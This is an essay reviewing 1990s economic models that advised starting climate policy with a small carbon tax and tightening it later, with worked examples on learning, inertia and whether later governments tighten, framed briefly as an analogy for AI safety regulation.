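# What became of the 1990s advice to start climate policy small and tighten later, and what it suggests for AI

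## The climate problem and the idea of a hedge

Climate policy is the set of taxes, rules, subsidies and treaties that governments use to try to limit the warming caused by carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gases. During the 1990s, several groups of economists used computer models to ask how fast governments should cut emissions when nobody knew how bad the warming would be. Most recommended starting with a modest policy, such as a low emissions tax that rises over the years, funding research, and tightening sharply if the outlook worsened. They called this hedging. Thirty years later, enough time has passed to ask whether governments followed this advice, and whether this kind of advice invites endless postponement.

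Writers on AI safety now argue over the same choice, because developers keep building more capable systems before anyone knows how dangerous they will become. Some favour light requirements that tighten as evidence arrives, and others doubt that these would be tightened in time.

### Stock and lag

CO2 builds up in the air, unlike chimney soot, which washes out within days or weeks once the chimney is shut. Land and ocean have taken up about 56 percent of each year's human CO2 emissions over the past six decades, according to *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), the digest of the physical science from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The rest stays in the air and adds to the total, or stock, which reached 410 parts per million in 2019, 47 percent above its level in 1750.

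The IPCC found that warming rises almost in a straight line with the total CO2 that people have ever emitted. Eighty20's *Carbon Overload* gives the IPCC's slope as about 0.45°C for every thousand billion tons, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tons in 2026, and one year at that rate adds roughly 0.02°C (43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45). A government that waits one more year can truthfully say that the year made little difference, but the additions accumulate. Many of the changes they cause, above all in the oceans, the ice sheets and the sea level, are irreversible for centuries to millennia, according to IISD's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021), which covers the meeting where governments approved the IPCC's summary. Holding warming at any given level requires net CO2 emissions to fall at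 least to zero.

The other half of the difficulty is delay. *Sequential Climate Change Policy* (Parson and Karwat, 2011), a review of the modelling literature, describes delays at each step between a new policy and its effect on temperature. A policy changes emissions slowly because investments and habits change slowly. Lower emissions change the atmospheric stock slowly because a year's emissions are small compared with the total. The stock then changes the temperature slowly because the oceans absorb so much heat. Even extreme cuts might take decades to produce a detectable climate response.

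Michael Grubb, an energy economist then at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, examined the lag in the energy system in a chapter of *Climate Change*, a workshop volume edited by Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues (1996). Power stations and refineries last 30 to 40 years, but Grubb thought it too hopeful to expect a country to replace them all cheaply in that time by building something else whenever one wore out. A coal-fired power station depends on railways, ports and mines, and their owners and workers depend on the power station. Poorly built houses and sprawling cities commit people to burning fuel for even longer. He thought that town planning in the 1990s could affect the cost of cutting emissions at the end of the 21st century.

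### Sensitivity, prices and models

Climate sensitivity, the best-known uncertainty in the physics, is how much the planet would warm, once the climate had fully adjusted, if the concentration of CO2 doubled from its preindustrial level of about 275 parts per million. When the economists were writing, the accepted range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, which the IPCC's 1995 assessment kept from its previous one, according to the Asahi Glass Foundation's page *1995 winners*. In 2021 the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* gave a best estimate of 3°C and a narrower range than the previous assessment had given.

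Part of the reason for such slow progress is mathematical. Warming sets off feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in the air, that produce more warming. If *f* is the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks, sensitivity is roughly 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*). An *f* of 0.5 gives 2.4°C, 0.6 gives 3°C and 0.7 gives 4°C, so equal steps in *f* produce larger and larger steps in temperature. Parson and Karwat note that scientists can learn a good deal about the feedbacks and still narrow the range for sensitivity by much less. That matters for any policy that depends on narrowing the range by a certain date.

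A carbon price is a charge on emissions, either a tax or the market price of a permit to emit. A firm has reason to cut a ton of emissions if that costs less than the price, and otherwise it will pay, so the cheapest cuts tend to come first. Economists in the 1990s usually quoted the price per ton of carbon, whereas current figures are mostly per ton of CO2. A carbon atom weighs 12 units and a molecule of CO2 weighs 44, so a ton of carbon makes 44/12, or about 3.67, tons of CO2. A price of $100 per ton of carbon is therefore about $27 per ton of CO2, and 7 billion tons of carbon make nearly 26 billion tons of CO2. The old prices are also in old dollars, which bought more.

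An integrated assessment model is a computer model that links the economy, its emissions, the resulting warming and the damage, so that users can compare climate policies. These models multiplied in the 1990s, as governments first took climate change seriously. Parson and Karwat explain that most of them assume a single decision-maker, for the whole world or for each large region, who picks the best policy over a horizon of 100 to 300 years. In one common design, the decision-maker fixes the entire path at the start. In another, the decision-maker optimises each period separately, with hardly any regard for the future. Neither design allows the decision-maker to learn something in 2020 and change course in response, so modellers who wanted to study a hedge had to add that learning to their models.

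### Why the decisions come in sequence

Parson and Karwat explain that climate policy needs a sequence of decisions because the problem combines lags with uncertainty. If the lags existed but governments knew everything, including the climate's sensitivity, the damage and the cost of every technology, they could write the whole plan today. Their actions would vary from decade to decade, but nobody would need to revise the plan. If governments knew little but the climate and the energy system responded instantly, they could deal with each year's conditions as they arose and would have no reason to act ahead of the harm. Because both lags and uncertainty are present, governments must act before the harm arrives, and they will get some things wrong and have to correct them later.

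Alan Manne, an economist at Stanford University, compared this to driving on a foggy road, where the fog stands for the uncertainty and the stopping distance for the lag. The driver wants to reach his destination quickly, but his speed should depend on how far ahead he can see and how fast he can adjust. He does not set his speed by the worst case, such as brake failure. Manne's prudent driver allows for the drawbacks of sudden corrections and hedges against both good and bad surprises.

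The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out two things. The driver who eases off the accelerator will also do the braking, and will want to, but in climate policy the braking falls to other people decades later, with whom today's governments cannot bargain. The stopping distance also grows with every new coal-fired power station. Grubb imagined a world that follows a path of late cuts suited to a ceiling of 550 parts per million, then learns in 2020 that it must stay under 450. It would have about 30 years to dismantle or transform more than two-thirds of its carbon-based infrastructure, an amount larger than the whole world had in 1996. He read the paths off published graphs, so the figure is rough. Acting on the lower ceiling and later finding the higher one safe would also waste money, but Grubb thought this the smaller risk so long as the early cuts were not drastic.

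Modellers represent the driver's position with two set-ups. In act-then-learn, the decision-maker makes one decision before the uncertainty ends and another afterwards. The resolution date is the year in which the model assumes the uncertainty ends. In the main comparison of the 1990s, which Manne summarised, it fell just after 2020. In learn-then-act, the decision-maker knows the truth before doing anything. Modellers use this unrealistic case as a benchmark for the first.

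A made-up example shows how a hedge relates to the value of information. Suppose the best first cut in emissions is 10 percent if climate change proves mild and 50 percent if it proves severe, the severe case has a one in ten chance, and the loss from a wrong choice is the square of the miss in percentage points. Someone who must act before knowing which case is true does best with the probability-weighted average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50, or 14 percent. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 4² + 0.1 × 36², or 144 units. Someone who learned the truth first would pick the right cut and lose nothing, so knowing it in advance is worth 144 units, which economists call the value of information. The expected loss would be 160 units with a 10 percent cut, which ignores the severe case, and 1,440 with a 50 percent cut, which prepares only for the severe case.

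Fourteen percent is a hedge, meaning a limited step taken under uncertainty. It lies between the best choice if the risk proves mild and the best choice if it proves severe, and it is closer to the first because the severe case is unlikely. Parson and Karwat report that many studies with much richer models also found a middle choice, and found that the preferred policies diverge once the uncertainty is gone.

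### The three parts, and when waiting is justified

People remember the small first step of a hedge, but it makes sense only if they then learn more and base a second step on what they have learned. A low carbon tax is a hedge only if it comes with research and a readiness to change the tax.

Learning is less automatic than most of the models imply, since in them the truth becomes known on a set date at no cost. Parson and Karwat, following the economist Charles Kolstad, distinguish knowledge that comes with time, knowledge that somebody has to pay for through research, and knowledge that comes only from acting, as when builders of a new technology learn how to make it cheaply. Where the last kind matters, putting off action until better information arrives can delay that information.

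Whether a government followed the advice depends on three questions. Did it take a first step of roughly the size that the models advised? Did it support the learning, and did evidence come in? Did its second step then follow the evidence? The second step did not have to be a tightening. If climate sensitivity had turned out to be 1.5°C and the damage slight, a government that kept its carbon tax low after 2020 would have passed the test.

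Deferral, by contrast, means putting off the first or second step without new evidence that justifies waiting. A government might decline to tax carbon in 1995 because the science is uncertain, promise to look again in ten years, and decline again in 2005 for the same reason. The second refusal might be sound if research in the meantime had made the danger look smaller, but if the danger looked the same or greater, it would be deferral, however reasonable each refusal sounded.

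Some good arguments for cutting later have nothing to do with learning. Richard Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body in California, and three co-authors made several in the same 1996 volume. Equipment needs time to wear out, better technology may be on its way, and money set aside for later cuts can earn a return. If removing a ton of carbon costs $100 in any year and investments return 5 percent, then $31 invested in 1996 pays for removing that ton in 2020. Richels and colleagues added that these arguments do not justify delaying cuts indefinitely, since any limit on the stock implies a finite budget of emissions, which continued delay soon exceeds. Grubb objected that the same discounting applies to the harm, which late cuts bring nearer. The $31 helps only if somebody spends the proceeds on removing the ton of carbon in 2020.

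A government that schedules a cut for later, for reasons like these, is therefore deferring only if it postpones the cut without a new reason when the date arrives. Planned delay and deferral can look alike for decades, which is much of the reason the historical record is hard to interpret.

"Delay should not be confused with inaction," Manne wrote, and he recommended a modest tax within a few years. The IPCC's Working Group III, in its *Summary for Policymakers* (1995), described the task as choosing a prudent strategy and adjusting it as information came in, rather than finding the best policy for a century. It weighed the risk of scrapping equipment needlessly now against the risk of having to scrap more later, in a hurry. It also warned that delay is a decision with costs, though it found no agreement in the literature on their size. Later sections apply the three-part test to what governments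 did next, then cover how far it applies to AI.

The 1992 UN climate convention had the structure of a hedge on paper. It set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would avoid dangerous interference with the climate, and it provided for periodic reviews, with new commitments to follow from them. In 1995 the parties judged developed countries' existing commitments inadequate, and the Berlin Mandate opened talks on stronger ones. The Kyoto Protocol gave those countries binding limits in 1997. The 2009 Copenhagen conference ended in voluntary pledges instead of a binding successor to Kyoto. The 2015 Paris Agreement asked every country to set its own target and renew it every five years.

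## What the model studies of the 1990s recommended

A government that expects to learn more should usually take some action in the meantime, but less than the worst case would require. The earlier example of a 14 percent cut showed this for a single decision. The next example uses invented numbers and adds a second decision, which the government makes once it knows the truth.

A government has two periods in which to cut emissions. There is a 20% chance that it will need to cut ten units in total and an 80% chance that it will need no cuts. It finds out which after the first period and before the second. The cost of each period's cuts is the square of their size, so cutting ten units in one period costs 100, while cutting five in each period costs 25 + 25 = 50.

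If the government knows in advance which case it faces, it does nothing in the good case and splits the work 5 and 5 in the bad case. The even split costs 50, and any uneven split costs more (4 and 6 cost 52). Since the bad case has a probability of 0.2, the expected cost is 0.2 × 50 = 10.

Without foresight, the government must choose a first cut, *x*, and pay *x*² whether or not the cut proves useful. Then, with a probability of 0.2, it has to make the remaining cut of 10 − *x*. The expected cost is *x*² + 0.2(10 − *x*)². This is lowest when one more unit of early cuts costs as much as it is expected to save later, so 2*x* = 0.2 × 2(10 − *x*), which gives *x* = 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. The expected cost is then 1.67² + 0.2 × 8.33², or 2.8 + 13.9 = 16.7. A government that did nothing at first would expect to pay 0.2 × 100 = 20. One that began with 5, as if bad news were certain, would expect to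 pay even more, 25 + 0.2 × 25 = 30.

If the bad case comes true, the second cut of 8.33 is five times the first. In this set-up the second cut is always 1/*p* times the first, where *p* is the probability of the bad case, so a less likely danger means a smaller first cut and a larger second one. The example also assumes that the government will make the second cut, as most models of the 1990s did and some later ones did not.

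### Pricing the damage

In *To Slow or Not to Slow* (1991), the Yale economist William Nordhaus made an early estimate of the right first step. He sorted the American economy by exposure to climate and found that about 87 percent of output came from activities that warming would hardly affect. He could identify damage from 3°C of warming equal to about a quarter of one percent of national income. He raised this to 1 percent of world output to allow for everything he had not measured, an adjustment he called purely ad hoc. His hunch was that the true figure would not exceed 2 percent.

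Carbon emitted today does harm for a very long time, so Nordhaus added up the future damage from each ton, discounting it at one percentage point a year above the growth rate of the economy. He estimated the harm at $7.33 a ton, so the efficient policy was to make every cut that cost less than that. These cuts would reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 11 percent, at a cost of about $3 billion a year for about $6 billion of benefit. Nine of the 11 percentage points came from chlorofluorocarbons, which governments were already phasing out to protect the ozone layer, and only two came from carbon dioxide.

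The result depends heavily on the inputs. If Nordhaus had discounted the future at no more than the rate of economic growth, the same 1 percent damage would have made avoiding a ton of emissions worth $33 instead of $7.33. With 2 percent damage as well, the value rises to $66 and the efficient cut to about a third of all emissions. With only the damage he could identify and his middle discount rate, the value falls to $1.83, which justifies hardly any cuts. The highest figure is 36 times the lowest, and he presented the whole range as plausible.

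This calculation does not include learning, so it gives the size of a first step but not a hedge. But the low damage estimates also shaped the studies that did include learning. In a review of the field in *Integrative Assessment of Mitigation, Impacts, and Adaptation to Climate Change* (Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues, 1994), Ferenc Toth wrote that cost-benefit models justified "only modest outlays." He added that few estimates of the damage exceeded 1 to 4 percent of output, and that modellers had very little data on ecosystems and treated extreme weather badly.

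In *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992) assumed that the world would eventually settle on a limit to warming, and asked which policy for 1992 to 2002 would make that limit cheapest to meet. They did not put a price on the damage from warming. The moderate policy was to save energy, and the aggressive one was to save energy and switch fuels. After 2002, the world would follow the cheapest path to the limit.

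Whether a moderate or an aggressive start was cheaper depended on both the warming limit and the climate's sensitivity. If sensitivity was 2.5°C, the moderate start was cheaper for any limit above 2.1°C, and the aggressive start was cheaper for any limit below that. The dividing line rose to 2.9°C if sensitivity was 4.5°C, and fell to 1.5°C if sensitivity was 1.5°C and to 0.9°C if it was 0.5°C. In the Paris Agreement, governments chose a limit well below 2°C, and the current best estimate of sensitivity is 3°C. By these figures, and assuming that both limits count warming from the same date, the aggressive start of 1992 would have been the cheaper way to meet the Paris limit.

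### Seven models and a one-in-400 chance

The largest hedging exercise of the decade was part of the fourteenth study of the Energy Modeling Forum, a Stanford programme that runs several models on shared assumptions. Manne reported the results for seven models in 1996. The models differed in how much detail they included on regions, energy technologies and the carbon cycle, but every team ran the same experiment, which Nordhaus had largely designed.

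Each team compared a base case with a bad case. The group wanted uncertainties that would matter for decisions before 2020, so it left out world economic growth, which could greatly change emissions late in the 21st century but not before 2020. The two it used were climate sensitivity and the damage from warming. For each, the bad value was the average of the worst 5 percent of a range drawn from a published survey of experts. This made sensitivity 2.3°C higher than in the base case and damage 7.8 times as large. The group treated the two as independent, so the chance that both would turn out badly was 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The decision-maker would learn the truth just after 2020.

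The teams first ran the learn-then-act version. In the base case, the best policy let emissions rise throughout the century, and even with high sensitivity emissions rose for another 50 years. Only high damage made it worth stabilising or reducing emissions within a few decades. The typical carbon price for 2000 was about $10 per ton of carbon in the base case and about ten times that in the bad case.

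In the act-then-learn version, the best path up to 2020 was close to the base case, which Manne found somewhat surprising. The results from the seven models provided no economic reason to stabilise world emissions before 2020. In most of the models, the carbon price for 2000 was $5 to $10 per ton of carbon ($1.40 to $2.70 per ton of CO2) and rose over time. A price of $10 per ton of carbon would have added about two and a half cents to the price of an American gallon of gasoline.

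After 2020 the price drops back if the news is good and jumps if it is bad, to above $100 per ton of carbon and in some models above $1,000 (about $27 and $270 per ton of CO2). In one model it stops at $465 because the modellers assumed unlimited carbon-free energy would be available at that price. Emissions fall to almost nothing by 2100 in four of the models and level off from the middle of the century in the other three. Manne expected people to disagree about whether the world could decarbonise so fast. He wrote that the answer depended on the inertia of the energy system and the cost of abrupt changes of direction.

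Manne did not equate delay with inaction. Besides the tax, he wanted intensive research into the climate and its effects, energy savings that would pay for themselves, and development of low-carbon energy. He and Richels had recommended a similar approach since 1991, calling it greenhouse insurance, with early cuts as the premium. The comparison is imperfect because home insurance pays out after a fire, while a climate hedge only reduces the task a government still has to carry out.

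### What the probability does to the price

The bad case understandably had little effect on the advice for 2000, since its chance was one in 400. Gary Yohe of Wesleyan University, whose model was one of the seven, varied the odds of a bad case in *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change* (1996). In his bad case, a 3°C warming costs 12.5 percent of world output, compared with 1.6 percent in his base case. The table gives his prices for a middling path of future emissions.

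| Carbon price, 1990 dollars per ton of carbon | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case known from the start | 1.74 | 4.18 | 8.07 | 11.46 |
| Bad case known from the start | 24.50 | 58.96 | 120.73 | 163.20 |
| Hedge, bad case has a 1 in 400 chance | 2.86 | 6.92 | 13.71 | 11.08 if the news is good, 210.49 if bad |
| Hedge, bad case has a 1 in 20 chance | 5.10 | 12.40 | 24.98 | 10.59 if the news is good, 200.47 if bad |

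Even a one-in-400 chance of both high sensitivity and high damage raises the price in 2020 by 70 percent, and a one-in-20 chance triples it. The one-in-20 chance assumes that the two always occur together, and Yohe found it hard to explain why they would. He therefore based his advice on a 5 percent chance of high damage alone, which gave a tax of $3.50 to $5 per ton of carbon by 2000, $9.50 to $12 by 2010 and $17 to $19 (about $5 per ton of CO2) by 2020. On the highest emissions paths, the tax reached $28 per ton of carbon in 2020.

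The table also shows an abrupt correction in the one-in-400 case, where bad news multiplies the carbon price by 15 within a decade and world emissions of carbon fall from 9 billion tons in 2020 to 6 billion in 2030. Because the price starts low, it has to reach $210 in 2030, instead of the $163 it would have been if the world had known the truth and acted on it from the start. Starting low is still optimal in the model because the extra early spending would have been wasted 399 times out of 400.

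Yohe also calculated the value of learning certain facts in 1995 rather than 2020. Knowing whether climate sensitivity was high was worth about $0.7 billion, and knowing whether damage was high was worth $19.7 billion. By his figures, the learning part of the hedge should have given priority to finding out what warming would do to economies and people over narrowing the range for climate sensitivity. However, the damage figures came from a survey of experts who were themselves guessing, so the comparison is only as reliable as their guesses.

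All these results assume that the answer arrives on time. In *Fixing global carbon emissions*, Yohe and colleagues listed Manne and Richels's work and Yohe's own among studies whose near-term advice rested on "arbitrary assumptions" about how and when knowledge would improve. But the advice changed little over the next few years. In 2004, Yohe, Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger were still recommending a tax starting at about $10 a ton.

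### Later cuts on the way to a fixed ceiling

The most disputed paper of the period, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds's *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (1996), did not weigh the damage from climate change. The climate convention called for a stable concentration but did not set the level, so they took various possible ceilings as given and looked for cheaper ways to reach them. They concluded that the world should follow its business-as-usual path for the first decades and then depart from it sharply. They argued for later cuts even if the ceiling was known in advance, so their argument did not depend on uncertainty.

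Richard Tol, then at the Free University in Amsterdam, summarised their four reasons and the replies in *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement* (1998). Richels and his co-authors also gave three of these reasons in the 1996 workshop volume: the slow turnover of equipment, improving technology and discounting. The fourth is that land and ocean have more time to absorb CO2 emitted early, so the world can emit more in total under the same ceiling. In Tol's 20-decade numerical illustration, a ton emitted at the start counts as only 0.16 of a ton against the final limit, and each decade of delay adds 0.04.

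Richels and his co-authors used four models to estimate the cost of a proposal that rich countries cut emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by a fixed date. They found that the cost to those countries could reach several percent of output. Letting governments choose where and when to make cuts of similar environmental benefit reduced the cost by more than 80 percent. But they counted only the cost of cutting emissions, not any extra harm from warming sooner.

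Michael Grubb, the most persistent critic, thought that each argument for waiting had a matching argument on the other side. In *The Timing of CO2 Emissions Abatement* (1998), he set out these arguments and placed rational policy somewhere between the extremes. For instance, the long life of power stations is a reason to avoid building more coal-fired ones in the meantime, as well as a reason not to scrap existing ones. Tol's list of replies included two that Grubb had made in 1996, about fossil-fuel infrastructure and earlier harm, as well as the argument that large uncertainties call for caution.

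Technology was the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Waiting for alternatives to fossil fuels makes sense if they get cheaper on their own, but if they get cheaper because firms build and sell them, waiting delays the fall in price. The IPCC's 2001 review, in *8.4.5 Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*, described several studies by Grubb, Minh Ha-Duong and others in which learning from use and inertia could shift cuts towards the present. It also described work by Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai, who found that progress through paid research shifts cuts later because it makes later cuts cheaper. In Tol's own small model, adding research also reduced the optimal early cuts. Adding learning from use usually increased them, although a strong enough learning effect could reduce them by making later cuts much cheaper.

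Not everyone who accepted the result drew the same lesson from it. Arnulf Grübler and Sabine Messner, in *Technological Change and the Timing of Mitigation Measures* (1998), repeated the analysis with a model of the energy system and confirmed that drastic cuts could come later. But they objected to following business as usual for as long as possible, because they thought work to develop and demonstrate the technologies that made later cuts affordable had to begin early.

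Christian Azar, a physicist at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, made what seems to me the most useful reply.

*The timing of CO2 emissions reductions* (1998) showed that nobody can judge the arguments for and against delay without first choosing a ceiling for the concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere. A ceiling of 650 parts per million would require little effort for a couple of decades, but a low one would require early cuts. Since no government knew which ceiling it would need, the dispute over timing comes back to the hedging problem, as in Grubb's example of a world that learns in 2020 that its ceiling must be lower. The Working Group III volume of the IPCC's 2001 assessment likewise traced the dispute to the combination of inertia and uncertainty.

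Tol agreed that later cuts were cheaper under a wide range of assumptions. But in every variant he ran, the best cut in the first decade was above zero, so the argument was about how small the first cuts should be and how steeply they should rise. He noted that the cheapest path puts the heaviest burden on later generations, who would then have a reason to relax the ceiling. If every generation bore the same cost relative to its income, the early cuts would be larger, though cuts would still grow over time.

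### Taxes, research or limits

The hedgers agreed more on starting modestly than on what a modest start should include. Nordhaus, Manne and Yohe expressed theirs mainly as a carbon price. Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, thought the debate over emission targets and timetables was about the wrong question. They wanted governments to spend the 1990s developing technologies that reduce emissions, reforming institutions and giving technical aid to developing countries. These steps were meant to make large worldwide cuts possible later, if they were needed.

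Their other work helps to explain this preference. In *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices* (1994), Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt compared moderate and aggressive starts again, this time with sudden changes in ocean circulation, methane sources, CO2 sinks and climate sensitivity. These shocks raised the long-run cost of dealing with climate change, but only a jump in sensitivity significantly changed which start was better for a given limit. The two starts differed comparatively little in cost, and innovations that made cuts cheaper offered substantial savings with either. If that is right, the choice between a moderate and an aggressive decade matters less than what the world can do at the end of it.

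A carbon tax and a research programme both prepare a country to tighten policy later. A tax of $2 per ton of CO2 changes few decisions by itself, but a government that already collects it can raise it when bad news comes, instead of having to create a tax just when it needs to be highest. Research doesn't cut emissions in the meantime, but it makes a steep rise in the tax easier to bear. Manne asked for both. A country that spent heavily on energy research and never taxed carbon would have followed Lempert and Hammitt's advice but only part of Manne's, so a test of what governments did has to look at research spending as well as carbon prices.

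Limits on warming divided the economists further, because the kind of limit can reverse the advice to start small. Yohe (1997), in *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach*, tried out an idea from German researchers, who defined how much warming, and how fast, people and ecosystems could tolerate. His stricter limit allowed 1.5°C of further warming after 1997 and his looser one 2.5°C, and both held the pace to 0.2°C per decade. A limit on total warming leaves time to make up for a slow start, but if warming is too fast in the 2010s, later cuts can't undo the breach of a limit on pace. On Yohe's middling path, the pace peaked early, at 0.22°C per decade.

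If the world had known from the start that emissions would follow that path, it would have needed a tax of about $9 per ton of carbon in 1997 to meet the looser limit, which is within Manne's range, and about $40 to meet the stricter one. Yohe then supposed that the world would not learn which limit it needed, or which of five emissions paths it was on, until after 2010, and would have adjusted fully by 2020. The expected cost was about $15.0 trillion if the world prepared for the stricter limit and then needed only the looser one, against $14.8 trillion if it had prepared for the looser one all along. It was $101.7 trillion if the world prepared for the looser limit and then needed the stricter one, against $83.8 trillion if it had prepared for the stricter one all along. Too much caution therefore added about $0.2 trillion, while too little added about $18 trillion.

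Yohe concluded that it was cheaper to aim for the strict limit from the start if there was more than about an 11 percent chance of needing it. His published, rounded totals imply an even lower threshold, under 2 percent, because even a small chance of an $18 trillion gain justifies a loss of $0.2 trillion. Either way, the best hedge might be to hold world emissions close to their 1990 level until at least 2020, which none of the seven models had supported. Yohe thought this was perhaps the first cost-based analysis to offer any support for such severe early cuts.

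The result depends heavily on the highest of the five emissions paths, to which Yohe gave an 18 percent chance. That path accounts for almost nine-tenths of the expected cost of meeting the strict limit and for most of the saving from preparing for it early. On the lowest path, meeting the strict limit costs only about $1 trillion. Yohe called his finding a hypothesis and asked other researchers to test it with more detailed models.

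Yohe was also unsure whether the limits were right, since they rested partly on a judgement that the world could not tolerate more than 30 centimetres of sea-level rise. He thought this clearly wrong for rich countries, which could protect their coasts or abandon them in an orderly way, but perhaps reasonable for poor ones. At the 11 percent threshold, the expected cost was more than $21 trillion, nearly the world's entire output in 1990. Invested at 3 percent, that sum would pay out more than $630 billion a year indefinitely, and Yohe asked whether the money could be better spent.

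## Later models in which tightening is not guaranteed

In one of Manne and Richels's act-then-learn studies, the world settles its energy supply for 2000 to 2020 before it knows how much harm warming will do. According to the summary by Valverde, Jacoby and Kaufman in *Sequential Climate Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the world sets no limits on carbon emissions after 2020 if the potential for damage proves low. If it proves moderate, emissions fall to 20 percent below their 1990 level, and if it proves high, to 50 percent below. The model leaves out the politics of getting the 50 percent cut through a parliament and persuading voters to pay for it.

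Most hedging models of the 1990s assumed that a single decision-maker, once informed, tightens policy immediately and as much as the facts require. Valverde and colleagues modeled the climate in more detail but kept that assumption.

In their 2011 review, Parson and Karwat worried that in these models the early decision affects the later one only by changing the costs and benefits of the later options. They were less concerned that the models had only two decision dates, since adding more would probably change little. A real government also leaves its successors laws that may or may not expire, agencies with a duty to review them, and companies that will lobby to keep or repeal them. An early government that does not trust its successors may do more than it otherwise would, for example by paying for clean power stations that make later cuts cheap, while one that does trust them may take advantage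 of this and leave them the work.

Parson and Karwat describe "negative learning", in which new evidence takes scientists further from the truth, sometimes for decades. This happened with forecasts of ozone loss and of the stability of the West Antarctic ice sheet. A later government could therefore act in good faith and still fail to tighten policy.

### A government that tightens half the time

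In the earlier example, there was a 20 percent chance that the world would need ten units of cuts, and each period's cuts cost the square of their size. The best first cut was 1.67 units, with an expected cost of 16.7. Now suppose that when the danger proves real, the later government makes the remaining cuts only half the time. When it doesn't, the damage is five times what those cuts would have cost.

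After a first cut of *x*, closing the gap costs (10 − *x*)² and leaving it open costs 5(10 − *x*)². The average is 3(10 − *x*)². The danger is real 20 percent of the time, so the expected cost of the whole policy is *x*² + 0.6(10 − *x*)². This is lowest when 2*x* = 1.2(10 − *x*), which gives *x* = 3.75 and an expected cost of 14.1 + 23.4 = 37.5. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of tightening.

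| Chance that the later government tightens when it should | Best first cut | Expected cost with the best first cut | Expected cost with a first cut of 1.67 | Expected cost with no first cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.67 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 90% | 2.19 | 21.9 | 22.2 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 37.5 | 44.4 | 60.0 |
| 0% | 5.00 | 50.0 | 72.2 | 100.0 |

When tightening is certain, skipping the first step adds only 3.3 units to the cost. If a government takes the recommended step of 1.67, an unreliable successor adds far more, raising the expected cost from 16.7 to 44.4 units. Raising the first cut to 3.75 recovers only about a quarter of that increase. The remaining 20.8 units come from the successor's unreliability, and no choice of first step can remove them. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 20.8 units for a law or institution that made later tightening certain,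 which is more than the entire policy would then cost.

The figure of five matters as much as the figure of one half. If leaving the gap open did only as much harm as closing it would cost, failing to tighten would bring no net loss, and the best first cut would stay at 1.67. People who expect mild damage therefore have little reason to care whether later governments tighten as promised.

### Webster's model of sticky policy

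Mort Webster, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the same problem into a model of the world economy and climate. *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods* (Webster, 2008) starts from political scientists' long-standing observation that policies tend to stick, which they and economists call path dependence. Legislatures seldom abolish agencies, and they usually change tax rates in small steps. Webster compared this to world trade, where governments signed a treaty to remove barriers in 1947 but free trade was still far from complete 50 years later.

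His model has two periods, 2010 to 2030 and 2030 to 2100. For the first period, the world picks one of six policies, with starting carbon prices from zero to $36 per ton of carbon (about $10 per ton of CO2). In 2030 it learns how fast the economy is growing, how much the planet warms and how much damage the warming does, and picks again. If it can change policy freely in 2030, the best starting price is zero, even though emissions cuts are warranted after 2030 in almost every case.

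Webster then made policy harder to change, in two alternative ways. In one version, changing policy in 2030 costs extra, and the extra cost grows with the square of the change. In the other, today's government has no control over policy after 2030. Chance determines whether the later government picks the best policy or something close to the existing one, and the modeller chooses how much weight to give each.

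In both versions, even slight stickiness raised the best opening price from zero to $5 per ton of carbon, or about $1.40 per ton of CO2. In the middle case for economic growth, this price would lower world emissions in 2030 by about 5 percent compared with no policy, and would reduce consumption by 0.05 percent. The version that left later policy to chance could justify higher opening prices, because there a steep tightening may not happen, while in the other version the world can always tighten steeply by paying more.

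A small push was enough to move the opening price from zero to $5. Webster gave high damage a probability of 18.5 percent, and his model without stickiness already switches to the $5 price at about 20 percent. In a variant with three periods, in which the world learns about the damage gradually, weak stickiness did not justify any opening price, and moderate stickiness justified $6 to $8. These prices are within or below the range that Manne had reported for 2000. So the model supports starting when the standard analysis would have waited, but only with a small price.

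Stickiness can also justify a weaker start. When Webster halved the cost of cutting emissions, the best opening price without stickiness was much higher, and adding stickiness lowered it. A government that might be unable to loosen a policy later has reason to avoid an extreme one now. He found that, in general, stickiness pulls the first step towards the middle. In the ten-unit example, by contrast, the later government can err only by doing too little, so its unreliability always pushes the first step up.

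Path dependence also reduced the value of information in his model, because later governments were less able to act on what they learned. Learning the truth in 2010 instead of 2030 was worth 0.19 percent of total costs if later governments could act freely, and 0.09 percent if path dependence completely determined their choices.

### Why a later government might not tighten

Webster's explanation is inertia, but later governments may also have their own reasons to refuse to tighten. In *Policymaking for Posterity*, Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) pointed out that even people who sincerely care about the future would rather have somebody else make the sacrifice. When the G8 countries agreed in 2008 to halve emissions by 2050, most of the work fell to people who had not yet taken office. If one generation does more, the next may do less because less remains to be done, and a generation that expects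 this has a weaker reason to start.

However, Summers and Zeckhauser thought the influence could run the other way if people saw themselves as part of a chain of generations. They compared this to a family that keeps its grandparents' antique furniture because nobody wants to be the one who sells it. They expected simple precedents with clear markers to work best. Complicated or overambitious schedules, they thought, would invite cheating, starting with the generation that wrote them. A small carbon tax is an easy precedent to follow, but it can also encourage later generations to do little.

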